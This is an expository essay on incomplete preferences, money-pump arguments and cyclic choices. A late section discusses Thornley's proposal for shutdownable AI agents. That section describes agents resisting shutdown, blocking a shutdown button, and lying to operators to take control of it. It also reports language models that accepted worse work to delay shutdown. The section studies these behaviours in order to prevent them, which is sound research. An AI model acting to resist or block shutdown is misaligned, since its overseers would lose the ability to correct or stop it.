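1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) is as good as (0, 0), and so is an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
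2. By independence, a gamble with one chance in four of each of these results is also as good as (0, 0).
3. Improve two of the results by adding four oranges to (−4, 0) and four apples to (0, −4), which gives (−4, 4) and (4, −4). By independence, the new gamble is better than (0, 0).
4. Now group the results differently. An even chance of (0, 4) or (−4, 4) involves only a difference in apples, so it is as good as (−2, 4). Similarly, an even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2).
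5. By independence, the improved gamble is therefore as good as a coin flip between (−2, 4) and (4, −2). So the consumer must prefer that coin flip to (0, 0), which contradicts Negative Dominance.

The consumer can rank many other trades, as long as these two remain unranked. These particular numbers would not apply to someone who always accepts two of one fruit for one of the other. Lederman also proves a version for consumers who are averse to risk, so the assumption about averages is not essential.

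So if preferences can have gaps of this kind, one has to give up either independence or Negative Dominance. Lederman explores giving up independence, and shows that Negative Dominance is consistent with the repaired form of stochastic dominance and with valuing a gamble at its average whenever the agent can rank all its outcomes against each other. Oddly, the consumer is then indifferent between having nothing and a fair gamble on apples, and between having nothing and a fair gamble on oranges, but not between having nothing and a coin toss that decides which gamble they face. People usually defend violations of independence by appealing to a desire for security, and Lederman doesn't see how that could explain this violation.

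Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance instead. In their example, a job offer comes with a choice of two packages. The plain package is $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday. The mystery package is a coin flip between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. A person could sensibly prefer the plain package because it offers more money and more holiday than the mystery package does on average, even if they can't rank it against either outcome of the coin flip.

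This seems the better way out. If the consumer took the coin flip between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) a hundred times, they would have a more than 99% chance of gaining both apples and oranges. Yet Negative Dominance rules out ever preferring a single flip to refusing it, however many times the consumer is offered one. Petersen's results on unranked options in trees with chance events also belong on this side, since they rely on valuing plans by averaging. Either way, the choice between independence and Negative Dominance doesn't help someone who takes the right box. Lederman's theory satisfies stochastic dominance but not independence, and it too requires the woman to take the dollar.

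### A dollar only on heads

A dispute about another small decision tree depends on a different meaning of "dominated". It arose from an argument by John Wentworth and David Lorell that agents do better by filling the gaps in their preferences. In the version with the egg and the album, the woman may take the egg or have someone toss a coin. If it lands tails, she gets the album, and if it lands heads, she chooses between the album and the egg plus a dollar.

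A critic of incomplete preferences argued that taking the egg is dominated. She could have the coin tossed and, on heads, take the egg with a dollar. On heads that plan gives her something she prefers to the egg, and on tails it gives her something she doesn't rank against it. So the plan is never worse and sometimes better. A defender replied that a plan is dominated only if she prefers the prospect another plan offers, and that she need not prefer this one. The critic's relation, which the defender called statewise pseudodominance, treats unranked outcomes as if they were ties. It differs from both kinds of dominance in the earlier dispute:

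| Comparison | Statewise dominance | Stochastic dominance | Statewise pseudodominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left box over right box | No | Yes | No |
| Coin toss over the egg | No | No | Yes |

The two completions from before can serve as a test.

| Plan | Value if the egg is 10 and the album 8 | Value if the egg is 8 and the album 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the egg | 10 | 8 |
| Toss, and take the egg with a dollar on heads | 9.05 | 9.05 |
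| Toss, and take the album on heads | 8 | 10 |

Taking the egg is the best plan on the first completion, so an agent who averages in this way doesn't prefer either of the other plans to it. On tails the two plans lead to different goods, and the difference may matter to her far more than a dollar.

The critic's standard becomes harder to accept if heads is very unlikely. Suppose its probability is one in a million. The coin toss will then almost certainly give her the album, but it still pseudodominates the egg. The critic would therefore require her to prefer the toss to the egg because of that tiny chance of the egg with a dollar, even though she is not required to prefer the album with a certain dollar to the egg.

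The critic's proposal was motivated by a reasonable worry that an agent allowed to have any preferences about prospects could excuse almost any choice by saying it didn't prefer the alternative. But stochastic dominance already limits such excuses, using only the agent's preferences between outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes.

The defender's second reply is that pseudodominance runs in circles. Francis and Gustafsson give a neat example with three equally likely states:

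| Ticket | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Egg and a dollar | Album | Egg |
| Second | Egg | Egg and a dollar | Album |
| Third | Album | Egg | Egg and a dollar |

The first ticket beats the second in state 1, and she can't rank them in the other states. In the same way, the second beats the third in state 2, and the third beats the first in state 3. So each ticket pseudodominates the next, and the third pseudodominates the first. This cycle matches up the states the same way at every step, whereas the critic suspected that such cycles depend on changing the matching.

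All three tickets offer the same chances. Each is worth about 9.37 on the first completion and 8.70 on the second, so an agent that averages is indifferent between them. An agent that had to prefer whatever pseudodominates would have cyclic preferences between these tickets, despite their identical odds. It would also pay a cent to exchange each ticket for the one it prefers, because a cent is too small to close the gaps when a dollar is at stake. The Upfront Money Pump used against the coffee drinker would then work on this agent too, so a rule meant to stop it from losing money would expose it to a sure loss.

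Bales and colleagues find a related principle attractive, though they don't rely on it. If some options are no worse than the alternatives in any state and others don't meet that condition, an agent must choose one that does. When all three tickets are on offer, none meets the condition, so the principle doesn't apply, but applying it to the tickets two at a time still produces a cycle. In their motivating example, the choice is between a certain A+ and a gamble between A and B, and they think one must take A+. But suppose the woman compares the egg and a dollar with a coin flip between the egg and the album. The egg and dollar are worth 10.1 on one completion and 8.1 on the other, while the coin flip is worth 9 on both. Someone who might care much more about the album could reasonably want a chance of getting it.

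A defender of pseudodominance could accept the cycles and avoid losses by planning carefully. *Bracketing Cluelessness*, which concerns choices with effects too uncertain to rank, takes a similar approach. The theories it defends seem to recommend giving up value for free over a series of choices, and it avoids this by extending one of the underlying ideas to whole sequences. But a critic who took this approach could no longer object that agents with gaps in their preferences need a plan to avoid losses.

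## Whether avoiding losses turns a partial ranking into a complete one

The woman with the egg and the album can keep her preferential gap and avoid every sure loss if she plans carefully. But planning carefully may amount to completing her preferences. If she ends up choosing just as someone with complete preferences would, never having ranked the two makes no practical difference. John Wentworth has argued both sides of this question.

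### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth first took up this question while trying to work out what a financial market maximizes, given that traders can't reliably exploit it. He concluded, as Wentworth and Lorell (2023) recount in *Why Not Subagents?*, that a market need not maximize anything. A market resembles a committee whose members each have complete preferences and can each veto a trade. The committee makes a trade only if every member prefers it, so no series of trades leaves it with something a member likes less than what it started with. Wentworth argued that we can view any unexploitable agent with preferential gaps as such a committee.

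The woman's committee would have two members, one who ranks the egg above the album and one who ranks them the other way round. Each member vetoes one of the two trades, so she keeps whichever she has, as Mandler recommends.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, later persuaded Wentworth that such committees do follow dominated strategies. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a committee of themselves, which has to choose a pizza. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

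| Topping | Lorell | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about where anchovy ranks. Wentworth vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom even when those two swaps would have gotten them pepperoni.

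They could do better if, before any offers arrive, they signed a contract in which each gives up one veto. Whether both gain depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose 20% of the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and the other 80% they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Lorell's average | Wentworth's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
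| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Both give them up | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Wentworth gives his up, Lorell does so with probability ¼ | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

If both give up their vetoes completely, Lorell loses because they trade away too much anchovy. They can solve this by drawing lots when they sign. With the right probability, they have anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces all the mushroom, a change they both like.

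The draw also removes the troublesome gaps. If Lorell gives up the veto, they rank pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. If Lorell keeps it, they still don't rank anchovy against pepperoni, but they now rank both above mushroom, so we can treat the two as tied.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that this trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and doesn't rank a third against either. The egg with a dollar, the egg and the album form such a triple, as do the options in any gap that remains when one of them is slightly improved. Without such triples, a utility function can represent the preferences. They conclude that an agent with gaps has an incentive to commit or modify itself until its preferences are complete.

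Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument that still needs a rigorous version, and they point out some weaknesses. The argument requires the members to agree on how likely the various offers are, or to find a way to bet on their disagreement. Oddly, the members also plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. They say this is realistic if a designer, or a process such as evolution, shapes the agent's preferences beforehand.

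### Whether the veto rule is to blame

Thornley replies that the committee loses because it follows a short-sighted rule, not because its preferences have gaps. Suppose the committee knows that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. A rule that Thornley calls Caprice excludes a series of trades if another available series leads to an outcome that every member ranks at least as high and at least one ranks higher. This excludes keeping the mushroom pizza, so the committee makes the first swap and ends up with either anchovy or pepperoni. A contract could not improve that outcome.

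If the committee can't foresee the second offer, it may keep the mushroom and miss the pepperoni. But then it doesn't know that it missed anything and has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won.

Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer who builds a short-sighted agent might want to fill the gaps in the agent's preferences. But this differs, Thornley notes, from the traditional conclusion that a capable agent would see for itself that it had to become coherent. A designer with a reason to want the gaps could also keep them and make the agent more far-sighted.

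Thornley doubts that filling the gaps would always help even a short-sighted agent. Suppose two decision trees are equally likely. In one, the agent can take the egg, or take the album and later swap it for the egg and a dollar. In the other, the egg and the album change places. If the agent takes the egg at the first choice with probability p in either tree, it follows a dominated plan with probability

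0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. A designer who made it always choose the egg, or always the album, would gain nothing by this measure.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the agent is as likely to take the egg in one tree as in the other. A committee with vetoes keeps what it already has, so if it starts with the egg in the first tree and the album in the second, it misses the extra dollar every time. It could get the dollar half the time by tossing a coin beforehand to decide whether to rank the album slightly above or slightly below the egg. So the contract helps an agent that can't stop using vetoes, but the agent would do even better by looking ahead.

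Wentworth answered that looking ahead isn't enough, because the agent also has to know which trades will be available. Someone offered anchovy in exchange for mushroom usually doesn't know whether an offer of pepperoni will follow. Thornley treats the swap as a gamble, using the agent's estimate of how likely the pepperoni offer is. Whether keeping the mushroom is then a mistake depends on what "dominated" means when there are chance events. Wentworth also suspected that the examples work only because the decision trees are small, but Petersen's results hold for finite trees of any size.

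### Why a single choice can't reveal a gap

Even if nothing pushes the agent to fill its gaps, it may behave as though it had. One critic who came to accept that Caprice prevents losses concluded that it also makes an agent indistinguishable from one with complete preferences. This is true of any single choice from a known, finite set of options. If the agent's preferences are transitive and it chooses an option X to which it prefers nothing else in the set, some completion puts X at the top:

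1. Add to the agent's preferences that X is at least as good as everything else in the set.
2. This could conflict with the existing preferences only if they already contained a chain leading from some available option Y down to X, with at least one strict preference along the way. By transitivity, the agent would then have preferred Y to X, which we have ruled out.
3. The enlarged set of preferences is therefore strongly acyclic, and any strongly acyclic preferences have a completion.

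The same applies to a whole decision tree without chance events, since each plan in it leads to a single outcome.

Thornley argues that the agent can be distinguished from a coherent one, giving the example of an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses to trade A for B+. If each trade reveals a preference or indifference, no complete ranking fits these choices. But an agent that ranked A highest and knew about all three offers from the start could have made the same choices, since the first two trades cancel out. The example shows a gap in the agent's ranking only if the agent treated the offers as separate choices.

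Petersen discusses a similar series of choices. In our example, the woman would first choose either an egg or an album plus a dollar, and then either an egg plus a dollar or an album. She keeps what she picks both times, and we can suppose that how much she values one pick doesn't depend on the other.

| First choice | Second choice | Complete ranking that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | Egg and a dollar | The egg is worth over a dollar more than the album |
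| Album and a dollar | Egg and a dollar | They are worth within a dollar of each other |
| Album and a dollar | Album | The album is worth over a dollar more than the egg |
| Egg | Album | None |

An agent with a gap in her ranking can follow any of the first three plans. Only the fourth is inconsistent with every complete ranking, but the second dominates it, leaving her two dollars better off. So if she foresees both choices and avoids dominated plans, we can't discover the gap by watching her once.

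### Two scales and a coin

Expected utility theory requires more than a complete ranking of the available options, because it also covers gambles. Suppose someone judges careers by pay and fulfilment, and prefers one career to another only if the first is at least as good on both scales and better on one. Law scores 1 for pay and 0 for fulfilment, poetry scores 0 for pay and 1 for fulfilment, and teaching scores 0.4 on both.

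Neither law nor poetry beats teaching, since each is worse on one scale. Some completion therefore puts teaching at the top, but no weighted sum of the two scales does. If pay has weight w and fulfilment 1 − w, law scores w, poetry scores 1 − w, and teaching scores 0.4 whatever w is. Either law or poetry must score at least 0.5, which is more than teaching scores.

This matters if the person can toss a coin to choose between law and poetry. The coin toss averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than teaching on both scales. Someone who values gambles by their average on each scale must prefer the coin toss, so choosing teaching would be dominated. If teaching scored (0.6, 0.6), the coin toss would not beat it, and teaching would rank first for any weight on pay between 0.4 and 0.6.

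More generally, if an agent can randomize among finitely many options and values gambles this way, every undominated choice maximizes some weighted sum of its scales, by the same reasoning as in the complete class theorem. One could avoid this conclusion by accepting Lederman's Negative Dominance, which forbids preferring the coin toss to teaching because the person prefers neither law nor poetry to teaching. But for agents that value gambles by averaging, avoiding dominated plans makes each choice look more like expected-utility maximization than the ranking theorem alone implies.

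It still doesn't determine the weights. The next time the person faces a similar choice, they may choose law even though they previously chose poetry, and a small rise in the pay of either might not decide the choice.

### Permitted choices and actual ones

For this reason, Petersen argues in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that we shouldn't infer an agent's preferences from the path it takes. The argument uses Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, those they require, and those the agent makes. Petersen's example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its preferences permitted it to go to the water instead.

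An agent that follows Petersen's choice rule may later choose one of two unranked options reliably, but only because it has already chosen a plan. On this view, the gap in its ranking would close only if its earlier choices reduced the set of plans it was permitted to adopt, and they don't do that in a decision tree the agent knows.

Wentworth objected that this merely moves the completion to the start, because the agent picks a plan at the first moment and then behaves as if it had a complete ranking that fits the plan. There can be such a ranking even though we may not know beforehand which one it will be. Petersen replied that no complete ranking fits, because the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again, even if one had been sweetened.

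Wentworth's description is good enough to predict the rest of a single path, but not what the agent would have done in a slightly different situation or what a second agent with the same preferences will do. So whether this answers the objection depends on why we wanted the agent to have gaps in its preferences.

### Offers the agent did not foresee

Petersen's defence is weaker when an offer comes as a surprise. Suppose the woman swaps the egg for the album, expecting no further offers, and someone then offers her the egg back for a dollar. Thornley's policy requires her to refuse, as does a version of Petersen's rule designed for such cases. If her only choice had been between the album and the egg less a dollar, she could have taken either. She now acts as if she ranked the album higher, and her original plan can't account for this because it didn't cover such an offer.

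One critic therefore suggested that agents like her complete their preferences gradually, filling each gap when a decision requires it. Thornley agreed that the preferences move toward completeness, but pointed out that they would get there only after the agent had chosen among a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

Petersen proves some limits on how far this can go, for trees without chance events:

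- If the new offers contain only options that the agent already knew about, no gap closes. The agent can still choose freely among the results that were acceptable at the start.
- If new options appear and preferences are transitive, the agent can still choose freely among available options that it doesn't rank against each other, provided that none is worse than any other option it has encountered.
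- If comparability is transitive as well, the options fall into classes, such that the agent can rank any two options in the same class but never two from different classes. There are then always at least as many options among which the choice stays free as there are classes.

Suppose that no amount of money could make the woman rank an egg against an album. Eggs with various sums of money form one class, and albums with various sums form another. However many surprise offers she receives, she will still be free to choose either the best egg or the best album. She may have to refuse the egg minus a dollar, but only because she has turned down a better egg.

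With two classes, the third result guarantees only two options between which she can choose freely, however many others there are. It also doesn't apply to most ordinary gaps. Suppose she can't rank the egg against the album, but would prefer the album if it came with a million dollars. She can then compare the album with the money to both the egg and the plain album, but she still can't compare those two to each other. Comparability is therefore not transitive, and the options don't divide into classes. Petersen also leaves open what happens when surprises and chance events occur in the same tree.

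### Gaps and the shutdown of artificial agents

Thornley wants agents to have gaps that no sweetening can close. An artificial agent can usually achieve more of its goals if it keeps running, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley and others have proved that agents with complete preferences will often have reasons to prevent shutdown or to cause it. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would want to do good work whether it was shut down early or late, but would have no preference between early and late shutdown. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), it would choose at random between the available lengths, without any tendency to prolong its run.

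If Wentworth and Lorell are right that agents gain by filling their preference gaps, this proposal is in trouble, because an agent might come to prefer a late shutdown and start to protect itself. Wentworth's objection to Petersen is also more serious here, because an agent whose preferences originally permitted it to accept an early shutdown could still pick a plan that involves stopping people from pressing the button. Petersen agrees that gaps alone don't prevent this, and relies on further conditions in Thornley's proposal.

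The most important condition is that the agent never makes itself worse off at every possible shutdown time just to make one time more likely than another. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of early shutdown, which would give it 1 unit of value, and a 10% chance of late shutdown, which would give it 3. It could block the shutdown button, which would reverse the probabilities but leave it with one unit less in either case. Blocking is worth 1.8 units on average and leaving the button alone is worth 1.2, so an agent that maximized the average would block it. Thornley's agent would leave the button alone, because blocking makes it worse off whether shutdown comes early or late.

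Thornley argues that filling gaps in the agent's preferences would not undermine this condition, because the agent already prefers to leave the button alone and would keep that preference. The argument assumes that resisting shutdown always takes resources the agent could use for something else. A critic pointed out that an agent might have idle computing time it could use to take control of the button, or that lying to its operators might take fewer resources than telling them the truth. The condition wouldn't forbid resistance in those cases.

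Thornley also concedes that an agent has no obvious reason to preserve its gaps. If the woman came to prefer the album, she would always choose it, and by her present standards this would be no worse than choosing the egg. She therefore needn't mind if someone offered to fill the gap for her. An agent might let its gaps disappear without resistance, although this is not the pressure towards complete preferences that Wentworth and Lorell described.

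Thornley and co-authors have tested whether training can produce such gaps. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents in small grid worlds with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same running time. The agents learned to vary their running time at random and to pursue their goal effectively whichever time they chose. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to language models and to neural networks that had to collect coins in unfamiliar grids. In October 2026 they reran the language-model tests with larger models, because the order of the options had partly caused some earlier results. The updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents* covers four models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, trained on 2,048 prompts that let them choose when to be shut down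 and how well to do a task. On a scale where 0 means always choosing the same time and 1 means an even split, these models scored 0.65 to 0.88 on new tasks, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for models trained with an ordinary reward. They still nearly always chose the better work for the time they had picked. In a further test, the models could make a late shutdown more likely by accepting worse work whenever the shutdown came. They did so in 66% to 93% of their answers, compared with 86% to 98% after ordinary training. When doing so raised the expected score only slightly, they did it in 45% to 73% of their answers, compared with 71% to 93% after ordinary training.

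The models' random choices look more like gaps in preference than indifference. In one training prompt, the best work scored 5 before an early shutdown and 9 before a late one, and the scores varied from prompt to prompt, yet the trained models still sometimes chose each shutdown time. But the models usually still gave something up to delay shutdown, so learning to choose at random only partly taught them not to give things up for a particular result. The models also had no earlier trades to take into account when they answered, so the experiments don't test whether the gaps would persist over a long series of offers.

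## Cyclic choices made while exploring

A coherent agent can look incoherent while it is still finding out what its options are worth. It may choose R over S, then S over T, then T over R, and each of these may be the best choice it could have made. These choices form a cycle even though its preferences never do, and an exploiter can't use the cycle to take the agent's money.

### Ten rounds with an untried machine

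Suppose an agent plays ten rounds and uses one machine in each. Machine S always pays 0.5 and T always pays 0.45. R pays either 1 every time or nothing every time, and one try reveals which. The agent has never tried R and thinks there is a 40% chance that it pays 1. Round 2 offers S or T, round 3 offers T or R, and all the other rounds offer R or S. The agent knows this schedule and wants the highest expected total payoff.

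In round 1, R pays 0.4 on average, which is less than S. But what the agent learns from R will help it in later rounds, so it has to compare whole plans:

| When it first tries R | Total if R pays | Total if R pays nothing | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 9.5 | 4.45 | 6.47 |
| Round 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 6.30 |
| Round 4 | 8.45 | 4.45 | 6.05 |
| Never | 4.95 | 4.95 | 4.95 |

In the first row, if R succeeds, the agent gets 1 in round 1, 0.5 from S in round 2, and 1 in each of the last eight rounds. If R fails, the agent gets nothing in round 1, 0.5 from S in round 2, 0.45 from T in round 3, and 0.5 in each of the last seven rounds.

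So the agent tries R at once. If R fails, an observer sees it choose R over S, S over T, and T over R, and might take it for another coffee drinker. But the agent ranked R first, S second and T last before the trial, and ranks S first, T second and R last after it. Neither ranking is cyclic. The three choices look like a cycle only because the agent made the first under the old ranking and the other two under the new one.

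If an exploiter charges for R in round 1, the agent will pay at most 0.17, because waiting to try R for free in round 3 is worth only 0.17 less. Once R has failed, the exploiter can't lead the agent around the cycle again, because that would require selling it R in place of S, and the agent won't pay for a machine it knows is worthless.

If R took several tries to reveal its type, the agent might pay more than once, but each payment would buy new information. An agent that knew R's type before round 1 would expect a total of 6.77, which is 1.82 more than it gets by never using R, so no plan with expected total fees above 1.82 would be worth following.

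A seller who knows that R is worthless can still collect the 0.17, and the agent will then end up with 0.67 less than if it had ignored R. But this is a loss to a better-informed trader, which Gustafsson doesn't count against an agent. The agent may also wonder why anyone is selling. If the offer made it think R had less than about a 10% chance of paying, it wouldn't try R even for free.

### What information is worth

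Trying R in round 1 costs the agent 0.1 on average, the difference between S's payment and R's expected one. In return, the agent has a 40% chance of finding a machine that will earn it an extra 0.55 in round 3 and an extra 0.5 in each of the last seven rounds. That chance is worth 1.62 on average, so the trial is worth 1.52 more than never using R.

The general principle is that information is worth what it adds to the agent's later choices. If the agent can get some news before choosing an option a, the value of the news is

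E[max E(u(a) | news)] − max E(u(a)),

where each maximum is over the available options. The first term is what the agent expects from choosing after the news, and the second is what it expects from choosing now. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, the difference is never negative, because it can always ignore the news. It is zero if the agent would make the same choice whatever it heard.

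A trial is also worth more when the agent can use the result for longer. If m later rounds will offer R or S, trying R is worthwhile when the probability that it pays is above 1/(m + 2). This threshold is one eighth with six such rounds to come, and one half in the final round. An agent that can first try R in the final round should therefore choose S, even though it would have chosen R over S a few rounds earlier with the same information about R.

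*The Gittins Index*, a tutorial by Scully and Terenin (2025), shows how an agent can compare several uncertain options. It uses Pandora's box, a problem that goes back to the economist Martin Weitzman. An agent can pay to open boxes, then keeps the contents of one. It has already opened a box worth 10, and two others cost 1 each to open. The first contains 14 with probability one half, and the second contains 18 with probability one fifth. Otherwise they are empty.

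The agent can open both boxes, and it does better on average to start with the second. Opening the second box, and then the first only if the second is empty, gives an expected total of 11.4, compared with 11.3 for the reverse order. If the agent could open only one more box, it should open the first, which adds 1 on average after the cost, while the second adds 0.6.

The Gittins index of a box is the lowest value a sure alternative could have for the agent to leave the box closed. It is 12 for the first box and 13 for the second. The best policy in Pandora's box is always to take the option with the highest index, where the index of an open box is the value of its contents.

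If a machine with a known payment were available alongside R in all ten rounds, it would have to pay about 0.87 a round to make trying R pointless. With only one round left, 0.4 would be enough. After R has failed, its index is zero. Each option has only one index at any given time, so an agent that follows the index can't choose in a circle unless the indices change. Scully and Terenin point out that the index gives the best policy only for a limited class of problems. The ten rounds aren't in that class, because the menu changes, but following the index still leads to the right machines here.

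Most models of search assume that exploring is worthwhile only because the agent might adopt what it finds. *Exploration Is Not What It Seeks* (2025) proposes that agents unsure how good their present option is can also inspect alternatives to help them judge it, even when they will almost certainly keep it. This could explain why people who look at many mortgages often stay with their current one. An agent like this would gain information about its own position even from inspecting offers it never takes.

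### Exploration that loses

Some exploration is not worthwhile. Suppose that after R has failed, the agent keeps picking at random in 10% of rounds. When the choice is between R and S, half of those picks land on R, and the agent loses 0.5 each time. It loses 0.025 a round on average for as long as it continues, or about 25 over a thousand rounds. This plan is dominated because always using S would yield at least as much in every round.

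The agent loses because it keeps exploring when there is nothing left to learn. If it halved the rate of random picks after every round, starting from 10%, it would lose only 0.05 in total, however long it played.

Random picks make more sense if R might change. With a hundred rounds left afterwards, one more try is worthwhile if the agent thinks there is at least about a 1% chance that R has started giving rewards and will keep doing so. But the agent should then time its checks according to how likely a change is and how long it could benefit from one. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025) studies this kind of problem and finds that an optimal agent eventually either stops learning or checks periodically. In the long run, it acquires information only when it also switches actions.

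Animals can lose food by seeking information they can't use. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) let starlings choose between options that brought food with different probabilities after a delay. The birds strongly preferred an option with a signal that showed, immediately after they chose, whether food was coming, even though that option was less likely to bring food and they couldn't use the signal to change the outcome. They did not show this preference when the signal came just before the outcome. The researchers argue that the same preference would increase an animal's gains if the animal could act on the information, as a predator does when it abandons a hopeless chase.

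### A reasoner with a black box

The agent with the machines learned from their payouts, but a reasoner may also learn from comparing its options. In an example from DRMacIver's notebook, a reasoner must choose between propositions and gets a reward if its choice is true. At first it gives proposition 1 a 20% chance of being true, and propositions 2 and 3 a 1% chance each. For any pair, it can ask a black box whether the earlier proposition implies the later one.

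The box relies on two links, one from 1 to 2 and one from 2 to 3, and each has a small chance of being unsound. MacIver sets this chance at 11%, which is too high to produce a cycle with these numbers, but 4% works. If the link from 1 to 2 is sound, 2 must be at least as likely as 1. The step from 1 to 3 needs both links, so the chance that it is unsound rises to nearly 8%. The reasoner therefore gives more weight to its original view that 1 is much more likely than 3.

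| Pair | Chance that the earlier one is true | Chance that the later one is true | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1.04% | 1.24% | 2 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.05% | 1.01% | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 1.80% | 1.23% | 1 |

Suppose the reward is a dollar and the reasoner holds a ticket on proposition 1. If it forgot each answer before the next comparison, an exploiter could charge it a tenth of a cent for every swap and repeat the cycle indefinitely. But a reasoner that remembers its answers can combine them. On the same assumptions, proposition 3 is then about 1.0% likely, proposition 1 about 0.8%, and proposition 2 less than 0.1%. The reasoner therefore refuses to swap 3 for 1, which ends the money pump. MacIver's claim that such a reasoner can't be exploited thus depends on memory, as Thornley's policy does.

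*An Example of a Choice Cycle due to Costly Information Processing* (1990) describes an otherwise ideal chooser whose choices between pairs can cycle because processing information takes effort. Less careful methods of comparison can also produce cycles. In *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, Rubinstein and Segal (2012) consider someone who samples each of two uncertain options once and chooses the one that did better. If this person draws fresh samples for every pair, the choices among three options can form a cycle, with a probability of at most 8/27, or about 30%. Reusing one sample of each option would prevent cycles, because three different numbers can always be ranked.

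A choice made too early may not express a preference. In *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020), people choose between QR codes and receive a euro for every black square in the one they pick. They all prefer more money, but with no time to look, they can only guess, so their choices don't reflect that preference. If they tossed a coin to choose between each pair of three codes, their choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time. With enough time to count the black squares, they would choose the code with the most.

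### Menus that carry information

Sometimes an agent learns something from seeing which options are offered. Suppose a canteen serves two dishes a day. It serves bean soup and fish together only on Mondays, when the fish is left over from Friday. A regular customer takes fish over an omelette and an omelette over soup, but takes soup over fish. These choices form a cycle, although the customer simply likes fresh fish best and old fish least. A waiter couldn't exploit this by offering swaps, because on Mondays the customer won't pay to exchange anything for the fish, and on other days they won't give up fresh fish for soup.

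In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen uses examples of menu-dependent choice to argue that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. For example, the record of the customer's lunches doesn't include the age of the fish.

*How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) adapts one of Sen's examples. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the basket, but would take an apple if there were two. This violates a standard consistency condition, under which an extra apple shouldn't reverse the choice between an apple and nothing. Yet the guest could be following one rule throughout, such as taking the last piece of food only when everyone else has had some, so inconsistent behaviour doesn't imply an inconsistent strategy, as Arkes and colleagues point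 out.

The guest's case differs from the customer's because the guest learns nothing about the apple. Taking the apple is a different act when it is the last one, much as staying at home becomes cowardly for Broome's traveller if he has turned down the mountains. In *Rationality, External Norms and the Epistemic Value of Menus*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) survey possible replies to Sen and discuss both kinds of case. They call the information that a menu conveys the menu's epistemic value.

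### Animals that choose in circles

An agent may also choose in a circle when it has nothing left to learn about its options, because the alternatives affect what it can do later. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, model an animal trying to survive the winter. Arkes and colleagues give the numbers. The animal uses one unit of energy in each period, can store up to 40, and starves if it runs out. It may feed in one of three patches:

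| Patch | Chance of finding two units | Chance of being killed by a predator |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | None |
| Middling | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Rich | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

If the agent's reserves are between 15 and 38 units, the best policy is to choose the middling patch over the safe one, the rich patch over the middling one, and the safe patch over the rich one.

The second of these choices is obvious, since the rich patch offers more food at the same risk. The other two depend on what the animal can do if it has bad luck. Suppose its reserves have fallen to 15 and it stays in the rich patch until they are full. If we ignore predators, its chance of starving first is about one in 14 million. In the middling patch it is about one in 20. So an animal that can fall back on the rich patch can feed in the safe one until its reserves run low. If its only fallback is the middling patch,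 it has to build up its reserves while they are still fairly high.

Nobody could exploit this animal by leading it around the cycle. It would give up some food to have the rich patch as its fallback instead of the middling one, but nothing to change back.

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, find similar cycles without relying on changes in the animal's reserves. Their animal maximizes its rate of food gain. It matters that what is available now indicates what will be available soon, and that some food takes longer to handle. While handling a slow item, the animal may miss a better one. How much this matters depends on what else is around, so an item the animal doesn't choose can affect which of the others it should take.

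The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares this to a small property developer who renovates one house at a time. If only houses A and B were available, the developer might prefer B. But because the houses take different amounts of time to renovate, adding a third house could make A the best one to buy.

### Were these agents coherent all along?

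One could object that none of these examples involves incoherence. An untried R is a different option from an R known to fail, just as fresh fish differs from old fish, and a safe patch with a good fallback differs from one with a poor fallback. If we describe the options properly, the cycles disappear. The forum post *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* takes this view of the foraging results and suggests that the animals' apparently irrational strategies may maximize utility.

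This is correct for the agent with the machines. It maximizes its expected total, so by the earlier proof its plan isn't dominated. It therefore isn't a counterexample to the money-pump argument, which is about cyclic preferences. The example does show that a cycle of choices doesn't establish that an agent has cyclic preferences or can be exploited.

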